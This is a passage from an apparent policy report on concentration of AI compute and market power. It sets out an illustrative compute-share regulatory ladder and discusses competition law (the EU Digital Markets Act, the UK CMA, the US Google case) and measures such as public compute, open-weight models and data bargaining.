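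One bank's trimming also affects the others. An article by the ECB, the euro area's central bank, warns that mismeasurement helps some banks at the expense of others because scores are relative. If several banks shrink their figures in December, the world total falls and an honest bank's score rises. The Basel Committee has called the practice "unacceptable" and suggested using annual averages instead of year-end figures, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*. The Federal Reserve also proposes averages for some indicators.

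### A ladder for AI developers

The illustrative ladder below applies these lessons to AI. No government has adopted it. The indicator is one developer's share of the world's working compute, averaged over the previous 12 months. Each step keeps the duties of earlier steps and adds new ones.

| Step | Begins at | Ends below | New duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | Quarterly reports on compute and supply contracts |
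| 2 | 10% | 8% | A yearly outside audit, and 60 days' notice of large compute deals |
| 3 | 14% | 11% | No new exclusive supply deals; existing ones end within three years |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | After one year's notice, government approval for any deal that would raise the share further |

OpenAI's estimated share at the end of 2025 would have put it on step 2 or step 3, depending on how many of the world's chips were running. Google DeepMind, with 10% to 13%, would have been on step 2, and Anthropic, with 7% to 10%, on step 1.

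The lower figures in the third column are exit thresholds. Without them, if a developer's average moved between 13.8% and 14.2%, the ban on exclusive deals would switch on and off, and the developer could sign such deals whenever the ban was off. Something similar happened to Bank of America, which moved to a lower bucket in the 2024 list and back to a higher one a year later (FSB, 2025). But exit thresholds can be unfair, because a developer that has fallen from 15% to 12% must still obey step 3, while a rival that has risen to 12% need not.

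The 14% line may look low for a measure meant to prevent dominance, but most measures take time to work. If a developer's share grows by a third each year, as in the earlier illustration of compute growth, it multiplies in three years by

(4/3)³ = 64/27 ≈ 2.37.

For the share to be under 40% when a three-year measure takes effect, the measure must start at no more than 40 ÷ 2.37 ≈ 16.9%. In general, if L is the limit, g the yearly growth factor and d the delay in years, the latest safe starting point is

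start = L ÷ g^d.

| Delay before the measure works | Latest start to stay under 40% |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 1 year | 30% |
| 2 years | 22.5% |
| 3 years | 16.9% |
| 4 years | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 9.5% |

The answer depends heavily on how fast the share grows. With a three-year delay, the measure would have to start by the time the share reached about 25% if it grew by a sixth each year, or about 12% if it grew by half each year. Nobody can be sure which rate will hold, which is a reason to leave some margin.

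Averaging adds further delay. When a share grows by a third each year, its 12-month average is about 13% below the current figure. A developer with an average of 14% therefore currently has about 16%, and would have 38% three years later. An average of 25% means a current share of about 29%, which would reach 38% after step 4's one-year notice period. Both steps therefore leave a small margin below 40%.

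The ladder also has a flaw. At this growth rate, the average would rise from 14% to 25% in two years, and step 4 would begin a year before the last exclusive contracts had ended under step 3. The regulator would therefore impose a heavier measure before knowing whether the lighter one had worked, contrary to the logic of the enforcement pyramid. If exclusive contracts had to end within one year instead, the developer would have about 21% when they ended, and the regulator would have another year to watch before step 4. But suppliers that had built data centres in reliance on those contracts would object, and might be owed compensation.

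### Where the ladder could fail

A rule that relies on averages works least well when a developer's share jumps suddenly. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Google DeepMind uses only part of it. If Google gave DeepMind all its chips, DeepMind's share could roughly double without anyone buying or renting more chips, and the 12-month average would take a year to fully reflect the change. The law could add a faster trigger, such as a current share five points above a step's line. It could also apply a step as soon as a developer agreed to a merger or supply deal that would take its share over the line, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law counts planned spending.

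A developer's share of compute might not reflect a jump in capability. If the developer found an algorithm that made its chips ten times more productive, its share would stay the same. The ladder therefore needs a separate trigger based on tests of unreleased models. This trigger could start an investigation and, if the developer's lead proved large and lasting, move it up a step.

Steps also create cliffs, where a small increase triggers a much stronger measure. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs $5 billion more capital if its score rises from 329 to 330, so it has a strong reason to stop at 329. If each 20 points added 0.1 percentage points instead, the requirement would rise at the same average rate, but crossing a threshold would add only $1 billion. The Federal Reserve's proposal also aims to reduce cliff effects. Smaller steps work for charges, but a ban on exclusive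 deals either applies or doesn't. A developer that stopped growing at 13.9% to avoid the ban would at least have limited its power, which is the ladder's purpose. The harm comes from temporary cuts. A developer at 15% for eleven months and 13% in December would escape step 3 if only the year-end figure counted, but using its annual average of 14.8% would keep it there.

False alarms are likely if the data are poor. Suppose a developer's true share is a steady 12%, and quarterly estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. About 9% of single readings would be 14% or higher. If the errors were independent, an average of four readings would be that high only about 0.4% of the time. But averaging can't remove an error that repeats every quarter, such as a wrong assumption about how long new chips take to install.

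How certain the regulator should be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary report wastes some staff time, so steps 1 and 2 could apply whenever the regulator's best estimate crosses the threshold. A cancelled supply contract may be impossible to restore, so steps 3 and 4 could apply only when the lowest plausible estimate crosses it. That would delay steps 3 and 4, and the regulator would have to lower their thresholds to compensate.

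A developer placed on step 3 would probably go to court, and an obvious move would be to challenge the world total by arguing that officials had missed chips in China or counted broken ones. Delay alone would help the developer. If a court suspended step 3 for a year while the developer's share kept growing by a third, that share would be about 51% when the measure took effect instead of 38%.

Legislators could reduce this risk by writing the percentages and the counting method into the law, which would leave courts less official discretion to review. An independent body could publish the world total each year before anyone applied it to a particular company, as the Federal Reserve does with the global totals for banks. Developers could then challenge the method early, while only reporting duties depended on it. The law could keep the lower steps in force during any appeal. Courts should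 still be able to suspend a step quickly if officials have misused the data to punish a company they dislike.

Finally, a developer could avoid the ladder by splitting into subsidiaries on paper. Four subsidiaries with 4% of the world's compute each would each fall below its lowest threshold, although their owner would have 16%. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that US law already has ways to deal with this, such as banking rules that treat companies under common control as one. They expect evasion to be easy to spot because so few companies can build frontier models.

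Secret agreements between companies with different owners are harder to spot. Two allied developers with 12% each would together have almost enough compute for step 4, but each would stay on step 2. The regulator could count them as one developer only if it found the agreement and showed that the agreement let them act together.

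## Can competition law hold back dominant AI firms?

Governments can already use competition law against powerful AI companies, without a ladder based on compute shares. Competition authorities can block deals, dictate how dominant companies treat their rivals and, in rare cases, break companies up. In the US, they usually have to prove to a court that a particular merger or practice harms competition. The EU and the UK can also impose duties on the largest platforms without first accusing them of wrongdoing.

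### Four tools, from weakest to strongest

Merger review is the weakest tool because it can only stop a company from adding to its power through a deal. In 2022, Nvidia gave up trying to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, after the FTC sued to block the purchase.

Partnerships are harder to stop because they may not count as mergers, as Britain's competition authority found with Microsoft and OpenAI. A civil-society statement published by the AI Now Institute (2024) accuses the largest technology companies of using partnerships to neutralise smaller challengers. A stricter law could require approval for any deal that gives an investor exclusive supply rights or first access to a developer's models, whether or not the investor gains control.

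A ban on self-preferencing goes further, because it limits how a company uses power it already has. The UK government's *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025) describes self-preferencing as platforms favouring their own products over competitors', for example in search results. A duty to interoperate requires a company to make its products work with competitors' products, so that customers can mix them or switch. The strongest tool is separation, which forces a company to sell or split off part of its business.

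The table gives examples of what each tool could do at each layer of the AI industry. Most of them go beyond current law.

| Tool | Chips | Cloud | Models | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger and partnership review | Nvidia could not buy a rival chip designer | A cloud company could not demand exclusivity when it invests in a developer | A leading developer could not buy a close rival | A developer could not buy the browser its rivals' agents rely on |
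| Ban on self-preferencing | A chipmaker could not put cloud firms it part-owns at the front of the queue | Amazon could not reserve its best chips for its own models | A developer could not keep its best model for its own coding tool | An agent could not steer shoppers to its owner's shop |
| Duty to interoperate | Nvidia would have to let its software run on other makers' chips | Customers could easily move data and programs to another cloud | Models would accept requests in a common format | Rival agents could use the same phone features |
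| Separation | Google would sell its chip business | Amazon would split its cloud from its shop | Google DeepMind would leave Google | Google would split its assistant from Android |

None of these tools creates more chips. If Amazon's data centres are full, the right to switch clouds helps a start-up only if another cloud has room.

Separation changes a company's motives as well as its conduct. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and also develops models, so it has a reason to favour its own lab, DeepMind, over other customers. It would have less reason to do so if DeepMind were independent. But Google designs its chips and models together, which may lower its costs, and a split could remove that advantage.

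Break-ups are also slow and don't always last. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company broke up in 1984. In 2005, one of the regional companies created by the break-up bought what remained of AT&T and took its name.

### How the EU designates a gatekeeper

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) is the most developed attempt to set rules for powerful platforms in advance. It applies to gatekeepers, large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. A company becomes a gatekeeper if it meets three requirements, and it is presumed to meet each one if it passes certain thresholds.

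| Requirement | Presumed if the company has |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | €7.5 billion of EU turnover in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year, and offers the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and customers | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
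| An entrenched position, now or in the foreseeable future | Met both user thresholds in each of the last three years |

A company that passes all the thresholds has two months to notify the European Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. Once the Commission lists a service, the company has six months to comply.

Companies can argue that they are exceptions. According to the European Commission, Apple reported in November 2025 that its advertising and maps services had passed the thresholds but argued that neither was an important gateway. Neither service was on the Commission's list in April 2026. The Commission can also designate a company that misses the thresholds, after investigating factors such as its size, its data and how hard it is for its customers to switch.

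The Commission must review each designation at least every three years. In April 2025 it removed Facebook Marketplace from its list after finding that the service had fewer than 10,000 business users. Meta had taken steps to reduce business use of Marketplace, which shows how a company can escape a duty by lowering its user numbers.

The three-year condition could make the presumption slow to apply to AI. If a company launched an AI agent in mid-2026 and passed the user thresholds every year, the presumption would not apply until early 2029. Notification, designation and the compliance period could then take another ten months. The Commission could move sooner by finding that an entrenched position was foreseeable, but it would have to make that case itself.

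### What gatekeepers must do

A gatekeeper may not combine people's personal data from different services without their consent, or make them sign up for one major service to use another. It may not rank its own products above similar ones from competitors, or use businesses' private data to compete with them. It must let people change default settings, switch services and transfer their data in real time. It must share search data with rival search engines on fair terms, and give outside developers free access to the device features its own services use.

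The DMA is a progressive measure with only one step, because its duties start at a single threshold and do not become stricter as a gatekeeper grows. Its penalties escalate with bad behaviour, as in the enforcement pyramid. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat violations, and systematic violations can lead to structural separation (Compliance Hub, 2026).

### Does the DMA cover cloud and AI?

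The DMA lists ten kinds of service, including operating systems, search engines, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not chips or AI models. Cloud computing was on the list from the start, but for years the European Commission designated no company as a gatekeeper for cloud services.

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), although both had missed its thresholds. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that cloud companies mostly sell to businesses through contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission instead relied on the two services' size, their leading position of nearly two decades and technical features that make it hard for customers to leave. It found that heavy investment in AI was reinforcing these advantages.

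AWS has about 28% of the world cloud market, Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%. If many small companies share the rest, the HHI is about 1,420, well under the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The Commission's broader test therefore identified a kind of dependence that the HHI would not show.

Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply, almost 19 months after the investigations began. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to appeal and that Microsoft objects to the Commission leaving out Google Cloud. OMI Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* also calls for an investigation of Google Cloud.

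The DMA duty most useful to an AI developer that rents computing power may be the ban on using business customers' private data to compete with them. FTC staff identified this use of data as a danger in cloud partnerships. But the DMA's ban on self-preferencing covers only rankings and related practices, and its general duty to give businesses fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. Amazon could therefore probably still reserve its best chips for its own models. A separate investigation into whether the duties suit cloud services is still open, and *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that the Commission may make "targeted changes" for these services.

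The DMA covers AI services only in part. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that the Commission's April 2026 review did not add generative AI to the DMA's list of services. However, the Commission planned to assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which the DMA defines as software that handles requests and gives access to other services or controls devices. An agent that books restaurants seems to fit this definition better than a chatbot that only answers questions. OpenAI has about a billion users worldwide, so it would pass the threshold of 45 million users if 4.5% of them used a listed service in the EU.

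The DMA already affects AI through its rules for older services such as Android. On 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services access to 11 Android features that its own services can use, according to *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026). An assistant is far more useful if it can read emails and check a calendar. The think tank Bruegel (2026) considers opening Android the first important test of whether the EU will stop one company from taking over consumer AI.

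EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) objects that opening deep system features conflicts with EU security law, which requires giving software as little access as possible. It also warns that the rules suit today's assistants better than agents that act without constant supervision. The DMA lets Google take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect Android, so a real danger can justify a limit. Bologa argues that regulators should test a gatekeeper's security claims and accept those that are well founded. This seems right, since Google's own assistant may pose some of the same dangers.

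*Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* points out that if the Commission designated an operating-system owner's agent as a virtual assistant, the owner would have to show users a choice of agents. The agent's users would also gain the right to take their data elsewhere.

### What the DMA has achieved so far

Most of the evidence on the DMA's effects comes from the body that enforces it. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) covers seven gatekeepers and 23 services, none of them a cloud service at that time. It found that:

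- smaller browsers had reported a surge in use after phones began to show users a choice;
- more than 40 companies had adopted new tools for transferring data;
- a significant share of users had refused to let gatekeepers combine their data;
- new messaging services could exchange messages with WhatsApp.

These changes are real, but they mostly show that people have more options, which doesn't necessarily mean that gatekeepers have less power. Forty companies could use a data-transfer tool without reducing Google's share of any market. The duties had also been in force for only about two years.

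The first gatekeepers had to obey the rules six months after designation, but enforcement has been slower. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for violations. Its investigation of Google's parent company, opened in March 2024, was still running two years later.

### The British alternative

Under a 2024 law, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power and a strategically important position, as well as annual turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. An investigation normally takes up to nine months, and the status lasts five years. The CMA writes duties tailored to each company, whereas EU gatekeepers all start from the same list.

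In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google strategic market status in general search, covering the AI summaries in its search results but not its Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of those summaries. Lawmakers could hardly have foreseen this use of publishers' content when the EU adopted its Digital Markets Act in 2022.

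Law professor Thomas Lambert compares three approaches to platforms' power: traditional US antitrust, the fixed rules of the EU's Digital Markets Act, and continuing oversight by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The British approach seems the best suited to AI. For example, the CMA could investigate a cloud company and write a rule on how it shares out scarce chips. But the company must wait while the CMA decides first its status and then its duties, and officials have more discretion, which lobbyists can try to influence. In January 2025, the British government replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business.

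### The Google search case

American antitrust law usually acts after harm has occurred. ITIF's *Antitrust Undone* (2026) reports that since a 1977 Supreme Court decision, federal courts have consistently rejected antitrust suits that show no evidence of harm to competition, except in cases of explicit collusion. Requiring this evidence protects companies from mistaken penalties, but it slows enforcement.

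In October 2020, the US Justice Department sued Google over contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He decided on remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the complaint, and Google appealed the following January. If a developer with 10% of the world's compute increased its share by a third each year, it would have about 42% after five years of litigation.

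ChatGPT came out two years into the government's case against Google, and generative AI weakened the argument for drastic remedies but widened the scope of the remaining ones. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying companies to make its search engine the default. Judge Mehta refused both, and allowed the payments partly because well-funded AI companies could now compete with Google for such deals. But he banned exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies.

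Bill Baer, who once ran the US Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argue in *Too little, too late* that after-the-fact enforcement is too slow for fast-moving technology markets. By the time a court identifies the harm, the monopolist may have used its profits to enter the next market. In *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, Wheeler and Baer (2025) called for a forward-looking competition policy.

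The FTC's case against Meta can support arguments for or against early intervention. In November 2025, a federal judge ruled that Meta, which had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, had no illegal monopoly because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. A commentary in Gulf Times concludes that enforcers acted too late. But the ruling suggests that a market can open up again without a break-up, as opponents of early intervention expect.

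Ordinary competition law can move faster when authorities use temporary orders, known as interim measures. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. By April 2026, it had twice set out its case for interim measures. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called this a landmark because the Commission had rarely used its power to impose them.

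### If the AI boom ends

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that an AI crash could resemble the railroad crashes, with dominant companies absorbing their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, about a quarter of US railway mileage went into receivership, and bankers such as J.P. Morgan combined bankrupt lines into larger systems.

AI companies could follow the same path. A start-up that has borrowed to build data centres needs steady revenue to repay its loans. If investors stop funding it, it may have to sell the data centres cheaply. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have other profitable businesses and could afford to buy them.

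Merger law might not stop dominant AI firms from buying other owners of compute. If Google, with 25% of the world's AI compute, bought an owner with 3%, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, would rise by 150 but stay below 1,800, and Google's share would stay below 30%. The presumption in the US merger guidelines that a deal harms competition therefore wouldn't apply. A second purchase of the same size would take Google to 31% and trigger it. US agencies may also consider a series of purchases together. But the guidelines make allowance for a failing company that has no less harmful buyer, and many sellers could fit that description in a crash.

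A bust would also cut some leading labs' compute budgets, so concentration among developers could fall while concentration among chip owners rose. Regulators could prepare by deciding which buyers would need special approval and by arranging for several smaller buyers to bid for a failed company's data centres.

### Could AI agents create a new monopoly?

*The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that all the major AI companies have released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026. These agents can buy groceries, book holidays and choose news, so one assistant might replace dozens of apps and websites. Colville, who works at the Open Markets Institute, argues that a company controlling such an agent could charge shops high commissions, favour advertisers and use personal data to charge each customer as much as they would pay. It could also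 influence people's politics or threaten to cut off essential services.

Competition restrains an agent's owner only if customers can easily leave. But by Colville's count, Google can connect its assistant to 29 of its own products and Microsoft to 18, which no start-up can match. People may also be reluctant to train a new agent after their current one has managed their email, calendar and shopping for three years.

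The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) examined the same market in France. Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic control more than 84% of it. Even if their shares were equal, the HHI would be at least 3 × 28² ≈ 2,350, so the market would count as highly concentrated under the US guidelines. But two of the three companies don't own a major phone operating system, browser or online shop, which weakens the claim that today's platforms will inevitably take over agents.

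The French authority also expects agents to direct 20–25% of online traffic by 2030, up from less than 5%, according to Forkast. The authority recommends applying the DMA in full and making agents interoperable.

The Open Markets Institute makes its case in a November 2026 report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, having already proposed remedies in *Open Markets Submits Review of the Digital Markets Act*. It called on the Commission to quickly designate companies that run virtual assistants and chatbots, including Apple, Amazon and OpenAI, and to investigate adding the large models underneath them to the DMA's list. It also wanted the Commission to stop gatekeepers from using data from one service to train models for another, and from forcing people to sign up for their AI services.

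Of these remedies, designating AI agents seems the most urgent, because data transfer and interoperability work best before people are locked in. Designating models is harder to justify while developers can switch between them by changing a web address.

### Are AI markets already competitive?

Opponents of early intervention have good evidence from the market for models. Open-weight models follow the leading models within months and limit what the leading firms can charge, and Anthropic has nearly caught up with OpenAI in revenue. Hovenkamp (2026) argues in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* that market shares can shift abruptly because products are free, switching is easy and people use several services at once. Hovenkamp cites the entry of Grok and DeepSeek as signs that dominant positions in AI are vulnerable.

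The evidence is weaker for other layers. Nvidia dominates AI chip sales, and the two largest cloud companies have led for nearly two decades. Personal agents are too new for anyone to know whether people will switch between them. So the case for waiting is strongest for models and weakest for clouds and chips, where a new competitor needs years and billions of dollars.

Critics also argue that rules made in advance will discourage investment. Howell's *Ex Ante Digital Regulation* (2026) warns that rules that increase competition in the short term may reduce innovation in the long term. ICLE's *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* draws on Jonathan Barnett's similar argument against presuming that large companies' practices are harmful. CCIA's *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'* (2026) prefers ordinary competition law for generative AI, though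 CCIA is a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

Many investors hope to sell their start-ups to large companies, and ITIF (2026) argues that strict merger rules can deter venture capital by blocking such sales. Suppose a start-up has a 10% chance of selling for $500 million and a 2% chance of growing into an independent company worth $5 billion. On average, it is worth $50 million + $100 million = $150 million. If stricter rules halve its chance of a sale, it loses $25 million of that value. But if fair access to phones and cloud services raises its chance of independent success to 2.5%, it gains the $25 million back. The effect of new rules on investment therefore depends on how much they would help start-ups compete, as well as how many sales they would block.

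ITIF points out that Europe, with its stricter approach, has fallen behind the US in innovation. But Europe also has smaller capital markets and many national languages and legal systems, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from competition policy. It also can't show much about the DMA, whose duties began in 2024, long after the gap opened.

### What competition law misses

*Causation and Power in Antitrust Enforcement* (Nachbar, 2026) explains that antitrust law prohibits only conduct that harms competition, and enforcers have to show that the conduct caused the harm. A developer that reached 40% of the world's compute through better products and lawful contracts might therefore face no case, even if it could then dictate terms to suppliers and governments.

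The DMA partly fills this gap, because a company can be designated a gatekeeper without any finding of wrongdoing. But it covers companies that stand between businesses and their customers. A lab that kept its best model for its own research could have a huge lead in capability even though the model had no outside users.

Some kinds of power have little to do with markets. Lambert notes in *The Limits of Antitrust in the 21st Century* that people now want antitrust to address everything from platforms' power over speech to income inequality. More competition can help with some of these problems, since a person who distrusts one AI assistant can choose another. But five competing developers could still all lobby for the same law or give the same government access to their users' data.

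Competition law also governs only conduct in markets. The DMA applies to organisations "engaged in an economic activity", which would generally exclude a security service that uses AI to monitor citizens. Competition law does not normally limit how a chief executive uses loyal AI agents to sideline the company's board.

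## Can wider access to compute and models narrow the gaps?

Competition law can stop a leading company from shutting others out, but it doesn't provide them with compute or models. Governments can also narrow the gaps by strengthening those who are behind. They can pay for shared compute, support open-weight models, help people bargain together over their data, and get data centres built in more countries. These measures avoid the main objection to progressive measures, which is that they penalise companies for growing, but they need funding.

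### Public compute

The simplest way to widen access is for a government to provide computing time to researchers who can't afford it. The US does this through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. The US National Science Foundation, which runs it, reports that the pilot has supported over 800 projects with more than 25 private partners.

In September 2026, NSF set out to make the programme permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will receive $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. That money pays for coordination and services, so it understates the value of the programme's compute. Still, it comes to $7 million a year, and OpenAI is expected to spend that much on compute about every 75 minutes in 2026.

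*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators that the NAIRR pilot supported. Even if each had 100 H100 equivalents, together they would have 90,000, less than half a percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none that came from academia. NAIRR is far too small to change that, but it can help academics test other people's models and develop more efficient methods, which takes much less compute than building notable models.

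Some awards of AI access may never lead to research. In *After the Award*, the chemist Olga Lavinda (2026) describes winning a 25-seat workspace from an AI provider. Her university required a review even of free AI tools, and eighteen days after requesting one she had received only an automated ticket. This is a single case, but seven of the ten access programmes she examined reported nothing about whether researchers used their awards or what came of them.

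### Open-weight models

Governments can also fund open-weight models or choose them for public services. Universities and small companies can then adapt these models without paying to train their own.

A good open model can take surprisingly little compute. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from 6 trillion tokens would need

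6 × (32 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.15 × 10^24 calculations.

The chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could do that in about 11 minutes at their theoretical top speed. But matching one model on several benchmarks is much easier than keeping up with the frontier. The open-weight models closest to the frontier are mostly Chinese, and Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI compute.

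In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) see two limits to this approach. The best closed models may keep or extend their lead, and people need capital to use open models profitably. Moonshot ran short of capacity after it launched Kimi K3, which supports the second point. Companies can also stop releasing open models at any time, so a government that wanted a dependable supply would have to fund some itself.

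### Collective bargaining over data

Vincent and his co-authors would instead strengthen the people whose work goes into AI, such as journalists, researchers and artists. They start from a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A newspaper might spend $50,000 on an investigation that competitors can summarise for free.

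Copyright, secrecy and public funding have preserved some of the reward for producing information. AI weakens copyright's protection because a model can extract the facts from an article without copying its wording. More of the value then goes to whoever has the money to act on the information. At the extreme, Vincent and colleagues foresee a "capital singularity", in which financial, informational and market power collects in very few hands. That prediction is speculative because it assumes that larger pools of capital will earn better returns, which they acknowledge has historically been an open question.

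They propose that trusted organisations negotiate with AI companies on behalf of many data producers, much as unions do for workers. The negotiations would cover payment, permitted uses and reporting. Producers would pool their data and block companies from training on it without a deal. Because competitors who agree on a price may break antitrust law, regulators would first have to create a "safe harbour" for these groups. Researchers would develop better ways to estimate how much a dataset improves a model, so that both sides know what it is worth.

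Matt Prewitt, one of the co-authors, had discussed this idea alongside two others in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* (Prewitt, 2025), an essay for the RadicalxChange Foundation. He argues that societies have rebalanced power after earlier inventions in three ways: personal computers became cheap, governments restricted the owners of printing presses, and industrial workers organised. The equivalents for AI are open-source models, state power and collective bargaining.

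Prewitt doubts that open models or state action would be enough alone. Open models may fall behind. A state may lack leverage over the owners of leading models, and if it controls one itself, it may stop answering to its citizens. Prewitt therefore proposes combining open models with closed data. A group with unique data could keep it private, train an open model on it, and compete with the leaders in its own field. If the group published the data instead, the companies with the most capital might gain the most from it.

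### Do data holders have enough leverage?

A data holder's leverage depends on what the developer would lose without the data. Suppose complete news coverage is worth $100 million to a developer, and each of 100 newspapers supplies a tenth of whatever the developer still lacks. Access to n newspapers is then worth

V(n) = $100 million × (1 − 0.9^n).

| Who refuses to supply data | What the developer loses |
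|---|---|
| One newspaper | About $300 |
| 80 newspapers together | $12 million |
| All 100 together | $100 million |

A single newspaper out of 100 has almost no leverage, because the other 99 cover nearly the same events. Organising helps a great deal, but even a coalition of 80 loses most of its potential leverage because the other 20 stay outside. Those 20 could be in another country, beyond the reach of any safe harbour.

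Data gives its holders more power when it has no substitutes. Prewitt imagines a public hospital system that puts a whole country's medical records under one trusted organisation, uses them to build a leading medical AI and sells the results abroad. No other supplier could offer the same records. Yet Prewitt accepts that specialised data is unlikely to be critical to the best general models, so the hospitals would gain power in medicine but little elsewhere.

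Data already used for training gives its owners less leverage than data nobody has collected yet. Such organisations have also had few major successes. Prewitt thinks earlier ones failed partly because they only passed on each member's preferences, whereas a union can commit its members to a common position. Some members would then have to accept deals they dislike. Owning data also doesn't provide frontier compute, so data holders would need to rent chips to train their own models. Bargaining seems likely to win some groups better pay but unlikely to restrain the leading developers.

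### Data centres in more countries

Governments can bring compute to their own territory by promising to buy some of it. The EU is doing this through EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing body. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invites companies to build up to seven large data centres. The EU and member states will buy computing time as an "anchor customer" and expect this to attract more than €20 billion of private investment. Agence Europe reports that up to four of the projects can each get as much as €500 million from the EU over two phases.

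EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each site to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful existing AI factory, which has 25,000. If the new chips match Nvidia's B200 and B300, each equal to about 2.5 H100s, seven sites would have between 1.3 million and 1.75 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects that a single SpaceX data centre in Tennessee will have 1.8 million in early 2027.

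The European sites will probably open no earlier than late 2028. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year until then, they will hold about 0.5% of it. Chips four times as powerful would raise that to about 2%. EuroHPC has already extended one deadline to February 2027 to let governments finish their budgets.

Poorer countries start with much less computing capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 will be 56 gigawatts in the US, over 24 in China and about 2 in all of Latin America. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends shared public facilities with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, and recommends that development banks help pay for access. Sharing makes sense where no single country could keep a large site busy.

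### How far behind is China?

Comparing data centres by gigawatts understates the American lead, because many data centres don't contain AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared individual sites. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, then calculated how much heat the units could remove to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

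The 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2, so the gap is large even at the top of the range. Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between the countries, since China has about a seventh of the US total. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A country whose chips are spread over many sites can still serve many users, but it may find very large training runs harder.

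### Export controls

The US widens this gap on purpose. In 2022 it began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China, though it has since loosened the rules. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. A month later, the Commerce Department began considering licences for such chips case by case.

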